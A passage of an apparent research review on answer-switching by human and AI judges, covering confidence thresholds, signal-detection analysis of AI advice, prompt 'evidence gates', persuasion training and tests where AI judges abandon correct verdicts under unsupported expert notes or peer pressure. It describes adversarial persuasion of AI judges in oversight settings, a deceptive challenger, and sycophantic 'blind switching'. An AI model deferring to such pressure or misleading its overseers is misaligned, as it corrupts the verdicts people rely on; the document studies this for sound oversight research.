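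Across all sessions, the 70% rule has little effect because it leaves the less confident judges free to switch. It gains 2.7 points under consultancy and loses 0.4 under debate. Every rule in the table does slightly better than free switching under consultancy, but under debate each stricter rule does worse than the one above it.

The gain from the 70% rule could easily be due to chance. If wrong switches and corrections were equally likely among the confident consultancy judges, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 31 would occur about one time in five, even if all the sessions were independent. They weren't, because each person completed several. The two-answer loss under debate is too small to support a conclusion by itself. Never switching under debate would lose 31 correct answers, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

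There are other reasons not to treat 70 as a recommended setting:

- The published bands meet at 70, so it's unclear where a judge who answered exactly 70 belongs.
- The ratings don't behave like probabilities. A person who is only 20% sure that a claim is true ought to answer "false", yet some people gave such ratings to their own answers. Those who rated their confidence below 40 were right about half the time.
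- The estimate assumes that the judges would have given the same ratings under the rule. A judge who knew that a rating of 70 would lock in the answer might choose 65 to stay free to change it.
- The consultant didn't know about any rule and was wrong about half the time. A more accurate consultant would have offered more corrections for the threshold to block.

The threshold separated correct from incorrect first answers about equally well in both protocols. First answers given with confidence of 70 or higher were right 68.5% of the time in consultancy and 69.9% in debate, compared with 53.5% and 56.2% for those below 70. But confident judges abandoned twice as large a share of their correct answers in consultancy as in debate, so the rule could preserve more correct answers in consultancy.

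The other study also suggests that confident judges can gain accuracy from debate. Carro and colleagues split their human judges at several levels of prior confidence, including 70, and found that the less confident group gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more accuracy. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and it is too small to account for the whole improvement. Accuracy across these debate groups rose by roughly 10 points or more, so the confident judges must have gained at least 5 points. They would have lost that gain if a rule had made them keep their first answers. The same 70% threshold can therefore help judges who hear a single consultant and hurt judges who hear a debate, even when their first answers are equally accurate.

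## Whether people keep to a suitable threshold

Nobody gave the human judges in these debates and consultancies a threshold, but anyone who accepts some challenges and rejects others is applying one. We can estimate how strict it is by comparing how often people accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. People had to spot things such as skin cancers, deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, and every question had two possible answers. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. They gave a recommendation, sometimes with a confidence level, but didn't argue for it.

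The AI system disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. The table gives these results per 1,000 cases and compares them with two simpler policies.

| Response to disagreement | Corrections | Wrong switches | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
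| Never switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What people did | 71 | 26 | +45 |
| Always adopt the AI system's answer | 210 | 130 | +80 |

When people disagreed with the AI system, it was right 62% of the time, so they should have switched to its answer unless they had a good reason not to. They switched in about 29% of disagreements. Compared with always following the advice, this caution prevented 104 wrong switches but blocked 139 corrections. People did better than if they had ignored the advice, but they got only a little over half of what they would have gained by always following it.

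These are averages over very different tasks, and always following the AI system would reduce accuracy on some of them. On book reviews, people alone were 88% accurate and the AI system 84%, so following it every time would have lowered their accuracy by 4 points. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate and the AI system 87%. The adoption rates are also partly estimates. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to use the difference between the groups to estimate how many would have switched.

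### Unwilling to switch or unable to tell

A person could gain little from advice because they rarely take it, or because they can't tell which advice is good. Berger and colleagues separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which uses the same overlapping bell curves as the earlier example with normally distributed evidence. One curve describes how convincing the advice seems when it is right, and the other when it is wrong. The person accepts any advice that seems more convincing than some cut-off.

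The model needs two rates, both measured only on disagreements. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Converting each to a position z on the normal curve gives:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The distance between the curves, d′, measures how well the person tells good advice from bad. The response bias, c, measures how reluctant they are to accept advice, good or bad. A cut-off halfway between the curves gives a c of zero, and a stricter one gives a positive c.

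The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. The curves overlap so much that correct advice would seem more convincing than wrong advice only 62% of the time. For people who distinguish the two this poorly, the best cut-off would accept 91% of correct advice and 82% of wrong advice. The net gain would be 85 answers per 1,000, barely more than they would get by accepting all advice.

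People would gain 69 answers with a cut-off at the midpoint, which doesn't account for the AI system's better record, but they actually gained 45. Of the 40 answers they failed to gain, about 16 are therefore attributable to ignoring the odds and about 24 to a further reluctance to give up their own answer. If their discrimination improved to a d′ of 1 and they stayed just as reluctant, the net gain would be about 77.

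Weaker performers should accept more advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in bias between strong and weak performers. Across 16 conditions with explanations from the AI system, people also showed no clear pattern of better discrimination or greater willingness to switch.

People aren't always this reluctant to change their answers. For the COVID-19 consultancies in which GPT-4o opposed the judge, the same formulas give a d′ of 0.65 and a c of −0.34. Those judges were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they changed their answers much too readily given that the consultant was wrong half the time. The tasks and participants differed, but a rule designed for people who ignore a label on a screen could be wrong for people facing a persistent advocate.

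### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which the person who gave the first answer doesn't decide whether to change it. A person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, that answer is used. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI system's advice, and the majority answer is used. Nobody has to decide how much to trust the AI system or admit a mistake.

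They tested this by pairing existing unaided answers. This method was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. The second person sided with the AI system in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people changed their minds. But the second person also sided with it in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong, while people deciding about their own answers did so in 20%.

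At those rates, 1,000 cases would produce about 149 corrections and 69 wrong switches, a net gain of 80. Always adopting the AI system's answer gives the same net gain, so on these averages the second person improves on human caution but not on the AI system. The second person did worse than a coin toss on the AI system's mistakes, presumably because they found the same cases hard.

At these rates, the second person therefore does better than ordinary advice as long as the AI system disagrees wrongly no more than about 1.1 times as often as it disagrees rightly. An AI system that chose when to mislead could exceed that ratio. The method also needs a competent second person. It did worse than advice with explanations in three of the 16 comparisons, all on the hotel reviews, where people were hardly better than chance. It also takes more labor, since between 20% and 49% of cases needed the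 extra person.

### Moving a criterion when the odds change

Advice experiments make it hard to tell whether people misjudge the odds or know them and fail to act on them. Psychologists can test this more directly by stating the odds. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recruited 319 people online, briefly showed them two squares, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked which had more. On some trials, a cue told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, the sides were equally likely, but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one.

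Under both cues, a participant should choose the less favoured side only when the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio above 3. In the terms used for switching, the first cue is like a prior accuracy of 75%, and the second is like a prior accuracy of 50% with wrong switches counting three times as much as corrections (λ = 3).

The table shows each criterion as its distance from the neutral point. Each range runs between the medians for cues favouring the left and the right. The last column shows the likelihood ratio that the actual criterion implies.

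| Cue | Best criterion | Actual criterion | Implied ratio (best: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 odds, before the dots | 0.76–0.79 | 0.55–0.58 | 2.1–2.3 |
| 3:1 odds, after the dots | 0.91–0.95 | 0.67–0.75 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 3:1 points, before the dots | 0.67–0.69 | 0.19–0.23 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 3:1 points, after the dots | 0.73–0.74 | 0.23–0.30 | 1.4–1.6 |

People shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservative criterion placement. The name is confusing because people here gave up the favoured answer too easily. The shortfall was much larger when points favoured an answer than when odds did. If an overseer tells people that a wrong switch is three times as bad as a missed correction, they may act as though it were only about one and a half times as bad.

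The result for odds needs a qualification, because the side that the cue favoured was correct on 66% of trials, not the 75% participants were told. The criterion that would have earned the most points therefore required a ratio of only about 1.9. Participants used a ratio lower than the stated odds required, but slightly higher than the real odds required. They got no feedback that could have revealed the difference. This doesn't affect the trials with unequal points, where the stated values were true.

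In another condition, participants answered and then said whether they were at least 75% sure. Being 75% sure also requires a likelihood ratio of 3, but the median criteria imply a ratio of about 1.5, so people called themselves 75% sure when the evidence justified being only about 60% sure. This figure is rough because it relies on noisy estimates of how well each person could see the difference in dots. Still, a rule that let people switch only when they felt 75% sure could be much more lenient than it looks.

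### Learning the odds from experience

Practice with feedback brings people closer to the best criterion, but slowly. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, Wismer and Bohil (2017) gave 84 students a simulated medical test. Students saw each test result as the height of a bar and diagnosed disease A or disease B. The diseases were equally common at first. After some practice, disease A became three times as common as disease B, but nobody told the students. The best criterion was again to diagnose the rarer disease only when the likelihood ratio in its favor was at least 3.

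Half the students learned by making a diagnosis and then seeing the right answer. The other half only saw the test results and the right answers. Both groups took a test without feedback after each of five rounds of training. The average ratio rose from 1.03 on the first test to 1.70 on the last in the group that made diagnoses, and from 1.04 to 1.23 in the group that didn't.

On the last test, the first group was 70% accurate and the second 64%. A student who ignored the bars and always diagnosed disease A would have scored 75%, and the best possible score was 78%. Because those two scores are so close, feedback gives a learner little information about exactly where the criterion should be.

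Individual students may have placed the criterion better than the averages suggest. Wismer and Bohil also fitted models to each student's answers. By the last test, a model that combined the best criterion with random variation offered the best balance of fit and simplicity for about 64% of the students who had practised making diagnoses. Much of their lost accuracy may have come from inconsistency, which a program that enforced the criterion could remove.

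People can also adjust too much. Maddox and Bohil (1998), in *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories*, reported this error in tasks where the best boundary between the categories was highly nonlinear. It would therefore be risky to correct for conservatism by telling everyone to use a more extreme threshold than the calculated one.

The dots and bars also differ from advice because the participants had no earlier answer of their own to defend. These participants protected the favoured answer too little, while people who received AI advice protected their own answer too much. Giving the odds too little weight could contribute to both errors, but it can't explain why people with AI advice used a stricter cut-off than the neutral one.

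### Telling people how accurate the AI system is

An obvious remedy is to tell people how good the AI system is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this with 377 people in the United States in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI system arrives at its recommendations.) For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

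About half the participants learned that the AI assistant was right roughly 76% of the time, and that it correctly labelled 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. The others learned nothing about its accuracy. The two groups revised their beliefs in much the same way, although in a survey afterwards the informed group rated the assistant's "Over 21" recommendations as more accurate (70.9% against 65.1%).

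Across both groups, the share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. It would have reached 76.3% if people had always adopted the recommendation. As in the data from Berger and colleagues, people gained from the advice but missed most of the possible gain.

The published error rates allow a comparison with Bayes' theorem. An "Over 21" recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. The calculation takes participants' first estimates at face value and treats the recommendation as independent evidence.

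| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Average estimate after "Over 21" | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31.8% | 7% |
| 45% | about 53% | 69% |

Participants who were almost certain changed their estimates too much in response to the recommendation, while those who were unsure changed theirs too little. The large changes may have been sensible, because participants who gave extreme estimates were often overconfident. The small changes matter more for switching answers. Unsure participants should have moved well past 50%, but on average they ended up only just past it, so the recommendation probably failed to change many answers that it should have changed.

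Kovach and colleagues also estimate two thresholds beyond which agreement stops having any effect, which are different from thresholds for switching. If a participant already gave a probability above 62%, an "Over 21" recommendation left it unchanged on average, as did an "Under 21" recommendation if the probability was below 31%. A Bayesian would have become more confident in both cases. Only 46.7% of participants individually met the test for having such thresholds, so the two numbers describe the average better than they describe most people.

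This pattern creates a problem for any rule based on confidence. If a judge's confidence stays the same after a reliable adviser agrees, it leaves out some of the evidence for the answer. If another adviser then argues against the answer, the judge will start from a confidence level that is too low.

### Being seen to rely on AI

A person may know the right threshold and still use another one because of how switching looks to others. Almog, whose rule for adopting AI advice appears earlier, tested this by hiring 450 freelance workers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. The workers chose a category, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could switch if it differed. They knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that a good score could lead to another job at double the pay.

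The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of the workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI system's answer. Almog told every worker that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI assistance, so the workers had no stated reason to avoid switching.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
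| Accuracy before advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in accuracy before advice could easily be chance, but the falls in switching and final accuracy were both significant at the 1% level. Workers whose switching was hidden were already too strict, since following the AI system every time would have given 85% accuracy, and being watched made workers stricter still.

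Being watched didn't make the workers more selective. A worker who sensibly requires more confidence before switching should first give up the switches they are least sure about, which are worth the least. Almog compared the watched workers with a simulation that cancelled 14% of the other group's switches at random. The gain from advice was 20.4 points in the simulation and 20.3 points among the watched workers, so their extra caution did no better than cancelling switches at random.

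The workers seem to have been right to expect a penalty. Almog later asked some of them to score other workers' records, with pay that depended on picking people who would be accurate. They still gave lower scores to those who had switched more. Three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the scorers saw final accuracy separately.

In Almog's model, without a penalty for relying on the AI system, the threshold on a worker's confidence in their own answer is 85%, the system's accuracy. If an evaluator subtracts λ points of accuracy for each point of reliance, the threshold falls to 85% − λ. (This λ is a penalty for any switch, unlike the earlier λ, which weights wrong switches.) The workers' own scoring implies a penalty of about 0.36, so a worker who wanted the highest score would switch only when less than about 49% sure of their own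 answer. Workers' actual behaviour changed much less, perhaps because they expected a smaller penalty or cared about getting the images right.

Telling half the watched workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not make them switch more often than the other half. When Almog offered to highlight one strength in workers' public feedback, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the unwatched group.

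An organisation that audits its overseers could accidentally create the same pressure. If a dashboard shows how often each reviewer deferred to an AI system, reviewers may defer less whether or not the system is right. Showing wrong switches and lost corrections separately would at least give reviewers a reason to avoid both. However, Almog's evaluators penalised switching even when they could see how accurate the workers were.

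### A written standard in football

Football has an evidence threshold in its rules. Under the protocol for video assistant referees, the referee must first make a decision on the field. A video official then checks certain incidents, such as goals, penalties and direct red cards. The original decision (the prior answer, in the terms used here) stands unless the video shows a "clear and obvious error", and the referee has the final say.

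Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues (2021), in *Video assistant referees (VAR)*, studied 2,195 matches in 13 countries. Referees' accuracy rose from 92.1% for initial decisions to 98.3% after video review. Review must therefore have corrected at least 78% of the errors and spoiled at most 1.8% of the correct decisions. Its selectivity was at least 54, far above the 11.7 needed to break even at that initial accuracy.

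A strict standard can work this well because replays are such good evidence. Footage of a ball hitting a hand looks very different from footage of a ball missing it, so few real errors fail to reach the threshold. The video official also has no assigned side to argue for. When a judge hears an AI system defend an answer on a subject the judge can't check, the evidence is weaker and the AI system has a side to argue for.

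The standard is also easier to apply to some decisions than to others. Officials can measure whether a player was offside, but whether a tackle was careless is a matter of opinion, and the protocol doesn't define "clear and obvious" numerically. One official might step in when 70% of referees would disagree with the decision, and another only when 95% would. Accuracy figures are harder to interpret for these incidents because the decisions can only be checked against the opinions of other experts. If those experts ask whether there was a clear error, they will count a doubtful penalty that stands as correct, but if they ask what the best decision would have been, they may count it as a lost correction.

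## Telling or training an AI judge to switch only on evidence

A sentence or two in the prompt can give an AI judge a written standard like "clear and obvious error". Tang and Lin tested an evidence gate of this kind in the experiments that produced the GPT-4o-mini count above. A model answers a yes/no question from an excerpt, then answers it again after being told that an assistant specialised in the field gave the opposite answer. With the gate, the prompt also tells the model to revise only if the excerpt supports the change, and to "rely on the excerpt rather than the source label" if the disagreement brings no new evidence.

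### When the challenger gives no reasons

In one set of trials, the specialised assistant gave only its answer. The table shows how many answers changed with and without the gate.

| Judge | Wrong switches, no gate | Wrong switches, gate | Corrections, no gate | Corrections, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 41 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
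| Total | 171 | 76 | 39 | 45 |

The gate prevented more than half of the wrong switches, and corrections went up slightly. Wrong switches fell for every model in all three subjects (medicine, science and law). The increase in corrections came from the science questions, where corrections rose from 9 to 16. In medicine and law together, they fell from 30 to 29.

Even with the gate, the three models would have done better by never switching. Without the gate, they lost a net 132 correct answers when the assistant disagreed; with it, they lost 31. Of those 31, GPT-4o-mini lost 28, Claude Sonnet 4 two and Gemini 2.0 Flash one. As in the earlier GPT-4o-mini count, the assistant opposed every answer, which makes never switching look better than it would against a more accurate challenger.

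The gate may not account for all of the improvement, because adding it also changed the amount of filler in the prompt. Tang and Lin padded their prompts to similar lengths with filler sentences, such as an instruction to take a moment to consider the excerpt.

A bare disagreement is also the easiest case for this gate, because an answer without reasons contains no evidence. A model that follows the instructions can ignore the other assistant and reread the excerpt, but the three models still made 76 wrong switches.

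### When the challenger argues

In other trials, the assistant also gave a two-sentence argument that referred to the excerpt. GPT-4o-mini had written these arguments to defend whichever answer the trial required. To apply the gate in these trials, the judge has to decide whether the argument is based on a correct reading of the excerpt, and a judge that could do this reliably would have little need for the gate.

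These trials used no filler, so the prompts differed only in whether they included the gate. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Tang and Lin report, and the count without the gate comes first.

| Judge | Correct at first | Wrong switches | Wrong at first | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 223 | 55 → 45 | 26 | 15 → 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 228 | 64 → 56 | 21 | 14 → 14 |
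| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 216 | 34 → 35 | 33 | 11 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 221 | 11 → 15 | 27 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 181 | 14 → 16 | 22 | 3 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 222 | 22 → 24 | 27 | 4 → 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 224 | 21 → 19 | 25 | 7 → 7 |
| Total | 1,515 | 221 → 210 | 181 | 60 → 61 |

Across the seven models, the gate prevented a net total of only 11 wrong switches. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose wrong switches fell by a statistically significant amount, from 24.7% to 20.2% of its correct answers (p = 0.013). Tang and Lin tested each model separately but did not adjust for this, and a standard correction for seven tests would make that result non-significant too.

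We know much less about how many corrections the gate blocks, because each model had only 21 to 33 wrong answers to correct. If the gate had blocked five of GPT-4o-mini's 14 corrections and produced no new ones, the model's correction rate would have dropped from 67% to 43%, but the difference would not have been significant in the test Tang and Lin used. The nearly unchanged total is encouraging, but a single model could lose a good share of its corrections without these trials showing it.

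### Stricter, more discriminating or inconsistent

An instruction can make the judge stricter about all challenges, which reduces both wrong switches and corrections. It can also make the judge better at telling valid challenges from invalid ones, so that wrong switches fall while corrections hold steady or rise. Or the judge may have no stable rule for switching, in which case both rates depend on details such as the wording of the prompt, and a good result in one setting is a poor guide to the next.

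The bare-disagreement results look like better discrimination, since wrong switches fell while corrections rose. In trials with arguments and filler, the gate instead made two Llama models stricter, lowering both rates by 15.6 and 6.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 11.3 and 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger fall in each pair appears to be in corrections.

Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, changed more answers with the gate. With arguments and filler, it changed about 9 of 247 answers without the gate and 21 with it (p = 0.004). Without filler, the increase was about half as large and could easily be chance. Perhaps the instruction to check the excerpt led the model to reconsider answers it would otherwise have left alone. If a judge rarely switches, it is worth checking that adding a gate doesn't make it switch more often.

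The choice of model mattered more than the gate. Without a gate, the three older models in the table (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) abandoned 22.9% of their correct answers when shown an argument, compared with 8.0% for the four newer models. But the newer models also corrected fewer of their errors, 19.8% compared with 50.0%.

The signal-detection measures from the advice experiments help separate the two explanations. Discrimination (d′) falls from about 0.74 in the older models to 0.56 in the newer ones, while reluctance to switch (c) rises from 0.37 to 1.13. The newer models therefore seem to be stricter, not better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Strictness suits a judge who is right 90% of the time, and the newer models lost much less accuracy than the older ones. Their remaining errors may be harder to correct, which would make their discrimination look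 worse than it is.

### Peers who all agree

A judge may see several other models' answers at once, and agreement among them can look like evidence. Qu and colleagues tested small models that had no gate on changing their answers, showing them the answers of six simulated peers without reasons. Their experiment illustrates the kind of peer agreement a gate would have to handle.

In the comparison condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The judges abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and fixed 32.7% of their errors. When all six peers agreed, these rates rose to the 62.9% and 51.5% given earlier, an increase of 47 points for abandoned correct answers but only 19 for fixed errors. Qu and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to mislead than to correct.

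The comparison condition exaggerates the difference because the correct answer already had more support there than any wrong one, so the 32.7% includes some of the help that peers can give. Qu and colleagues offer two other explanations: the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and a bare answer may create doubt without showing the model where it went wrong.

The averages also combine models that behave very differently.

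| Judge | Wrong-switch rate, split peers → all wrong | Correction rate, split peers → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B adopted its peers' unanimous answer nearly every time, so its final accuracy would be close to theirs. Gemma 2 9B rarely changed its answer, and when it did, the answer it dropped was more often correct than wrong. Mistral 7B seemed to have no stable rule for switching. It abandoned half its correct answers even when its peers were split, and it changed 44.3% of its answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

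Qu and colleagues then added a reflection step. After seeing the peers' views and answering, the model reviewed the conversation and revised its answer if necessary. This made the models less likely to change their answers at all, as a stricter threshold does. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced wrong switches only when the peers were unanimously wrong. Neither method reliably prevented wrong switches while preserving corrections.

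### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge with tools can check for itself what happened. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges the full record of another AI agent's work, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed its task. It then judged the same work again with a note in its instructions claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

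The note reversed 11% to 38% of correct verdicts and 33% to 65% of wrong ones, depending on the judge. Without a note, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge, at 76.3%. Its accuracy fell to 62.3% when a note contradicted each of its verdicts.

The judges often had the right evidence when they switched. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the agent. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent out of deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had three AI models classify the wrong switches by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, between 67% and 75% of wrong switches were of this kind. Their wrong switches were also more common in longer investigations, though this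 may be because difficult cases take longer.

An instruction should help here because the judge has already found the evidence and only needs to rely on it. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their rates.

| Remedy | Wrong-switch rate | Correction rate | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.72 |
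| Warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Checklist requiring cited evidence | 16% | 19% | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The one-line warning prevented the most wrong switches, but almost entirely by making the judge less willing to switch, with little change in its ability to tell when switching was right. The checklist blocked many corrections and few wrong switches, even though its wording comes closest to telling the judge to switch only on evidence. The warning may also work less well elsewhere, since Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

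At these rates, if notes always contradict the judge, the warning is better than no remedy only when prior accuracy is above 58%. Above 71%, never switching is better still, which is most simply done by leaving the note out of the prompt.

### Corrections for good reasons and lucky deference

A correction rate doesn't show why the judge changed its answer. Brown and colleagues also had AI models classify the corrections across all four judges. In 33% of the corrections, the note prompted a new check that settled the question. In 38%, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had. The remaining 29% were lucky deference, where the judge adopted the note's verdict without any new evidence and the note happened to be right.

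In one case, the judge corrected its verdict after making a new check. An agent had reported that *Fanny and Alexander* was on the film director Ari Aster's list of favourite films from the Criterion catalogue. The web page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed that the claim was plausible and passed the agent. With a note saying, correctly, that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw for itself that the film wasn't on the list, and failed the agent.

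Lucky deference, in which a judge switches to the right answer without evidence for it, raises accuracy as much as a grounded correction does. But the same deference would produce a wrong switch if the challenger were wrong, so an overseer shouldn't count it as evidence that the judge can tell good challenges from bad ones. It may be reasonable to give up these lucky switches in exchange for protection against a deceptive arguer.

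The warning probably also blocked many corrections that had good grounds. If 29% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's corrections were lucky, blocking only those would have lowered its correction rate from 30% to about 21%, but the warning lowered it to 12%. This estimate is rough because the 29% comes from all four judges and a wider range of judgments.

Rewording the challenge may work better. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which of seven or nine kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. When told in an expert's note that every kind was present, it marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. When only asked to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. A system that passes objections to a judge could therefore rephrase them as things to verify. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether the judge would still make valid corrections if objections were rephrased this way.

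### Training a model to resist and accept

Developers can also train a judge to respond differently to challenges. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Their models are now several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because it tested training models only to resist or only to accept persuasion against training them to do both.

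The training data came from conversations about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. They then took turns to persuade and respond. The persuader had separate prompts for a logical argument, an emotional appeal and an appeal to its own credibility, while the responder had prompts to be receptive or resistant. Each prompt produced a different reply, so every conversation branched into a tree up to four turns deep.

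Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave a reply one point if its answer was correct, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. A reply that said only "I disagree" could score well if it led to correct answers later. They paired alternative replies from the same point in a conversation, kept the pairs whose answers differed, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Some pairs taught a model to keep a correct answer and others to give up a wrong one.

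The resist-only version used only the pairs that reward holding firm, and the accept-only version used only the pairs that reward giving way. The balanced version used equal numbers of both. In half the test conversations, a correct answer was challenged with a wrong one, and in the other half, a wrong answer was challenged with a correct one. Each cell below gives the wrong-switch rate, followed by the correction rate.

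| Training | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5%, 61.5% | 72.9%, 59.2% | 74.7%, 65.6% |
| Accept-only | 58.3%, 66.2% | 72.4%, 57.4% | 79.1%, 62.6% |
| Resist-only | 49.3%, 13.7% | 45.3%, 19.4% | 35.3%, 22.4% |
| Balanced | 19.6%, 68.7% | 38.3%, 60.2% | 47.0%, 59.2% |

Resist-only training made the two smaller models stricter about switching. They made far fewer wrong switches but also about two thirds fewer corrections. The training didn't reduce wrong switches for the 70B model, probably because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

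Balanced training made the judges better at telling when to switch. Wrong switches fell by 26 to 35 points, while the change in corrections ranged from −6 to +7 points. The 70B model ended with the fewest wrong switches and the most corrections, although all the training conversations came from much smaller models.

A test that contains only bad challenges would have hidden this difference. When an adversary tried to persuade the 70B model of false claims, it accepted them 61% of the time without training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after resist-only training. A developer who used only this test would have chosen the resist-only model, even though it rejected 86% of corrections.

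Even the balanced 70B model would not suit every judging task. Its selectivity is 3.5, so if a challenger opposed every answer, switching would lower the model's accuracy whenever it started above 78%. The test used equal numbers of correct and wrong starting answers, which makes switching look much better than it would for a judge that starts out 90% correct.

### What the trained model learned

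Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined which features determined whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers. They considered the model's probability for each of the two answers, its uncertainty about the question, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the new answer was correct. A statistical model using all these features predicted the decision correctly in 96.4% of cases, and one using only the two probabilities did so in 95.9%.

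The trained model therefore applied something like a margin rule, comparing how plausible the two answers seemed and choosing the more plausible one. A challenger gained little by sounding sure, which is what we want from a judge.

This rule's weakness is that it depends on what the judge already knows. On trivia questions, a model often finds the right answer plausible once someone mentions it, even if the model didn't come up with it. In scalable oversight, the judge may know too little to tell which answer is likelier, and a false answer may seem more plausible. A judge following the rule would then reject good corrections as consistently as bad ones.

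Training made the models' behaviour more stable. When an untrained 70B model discussed trivia with an untrained 8B model, their final accuracy depended heavily on which spoke first. If the stronger model went first, the weaker one tended to lower its accuracy. Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of this effect. The improvement also carried over to commonsense questions, where the accuracy gap between the two speaking orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

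### Blind switching

More recent tests show large differences in how well untrained judges separate good suggestions from bad ones. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. A model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", it then saw another option, which could be right or wrong, and had to either keep its answer or switch to the new option.

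These figures measure the model's ability to accept a good suggestion and reject a bad one, but they aren't the usual correction and wrong-switch rates because the model began with a correct abstention instead of a wrong answer. The ranges cover the three sets of questions.

| Judge | Switched to a correct suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89–93% | 4–21% |
| GPT-4o | 91–94% | 15–53% |
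| Llama 3.1 70B | 86–93% | 39–60% |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B) | 47–53% | 47–49% |

Guo and colleagues call the Qwen 3 pattern blind switching, because the model adopts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. No threshold would help a judge that tells them apart this poorly. Guo and colleagues suspect the models are trying to please the user. But rates so close to 50% could also mean the models were more or less guessing between "stick" and "switch", especially since the experiment asked for direct answers without reasoning.

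GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did very well at accepting correct suggestions, but they also accepted many wrong ones, so some of their good decisions may have come from deferring to a suggestion that happened to be right. GPT-5.2 was much better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. It also knew more medicine than the other models, answering 79% to 91% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly. This fits the idea that a judge can recognise a good suggestion when it could nearly have found the answer alone.

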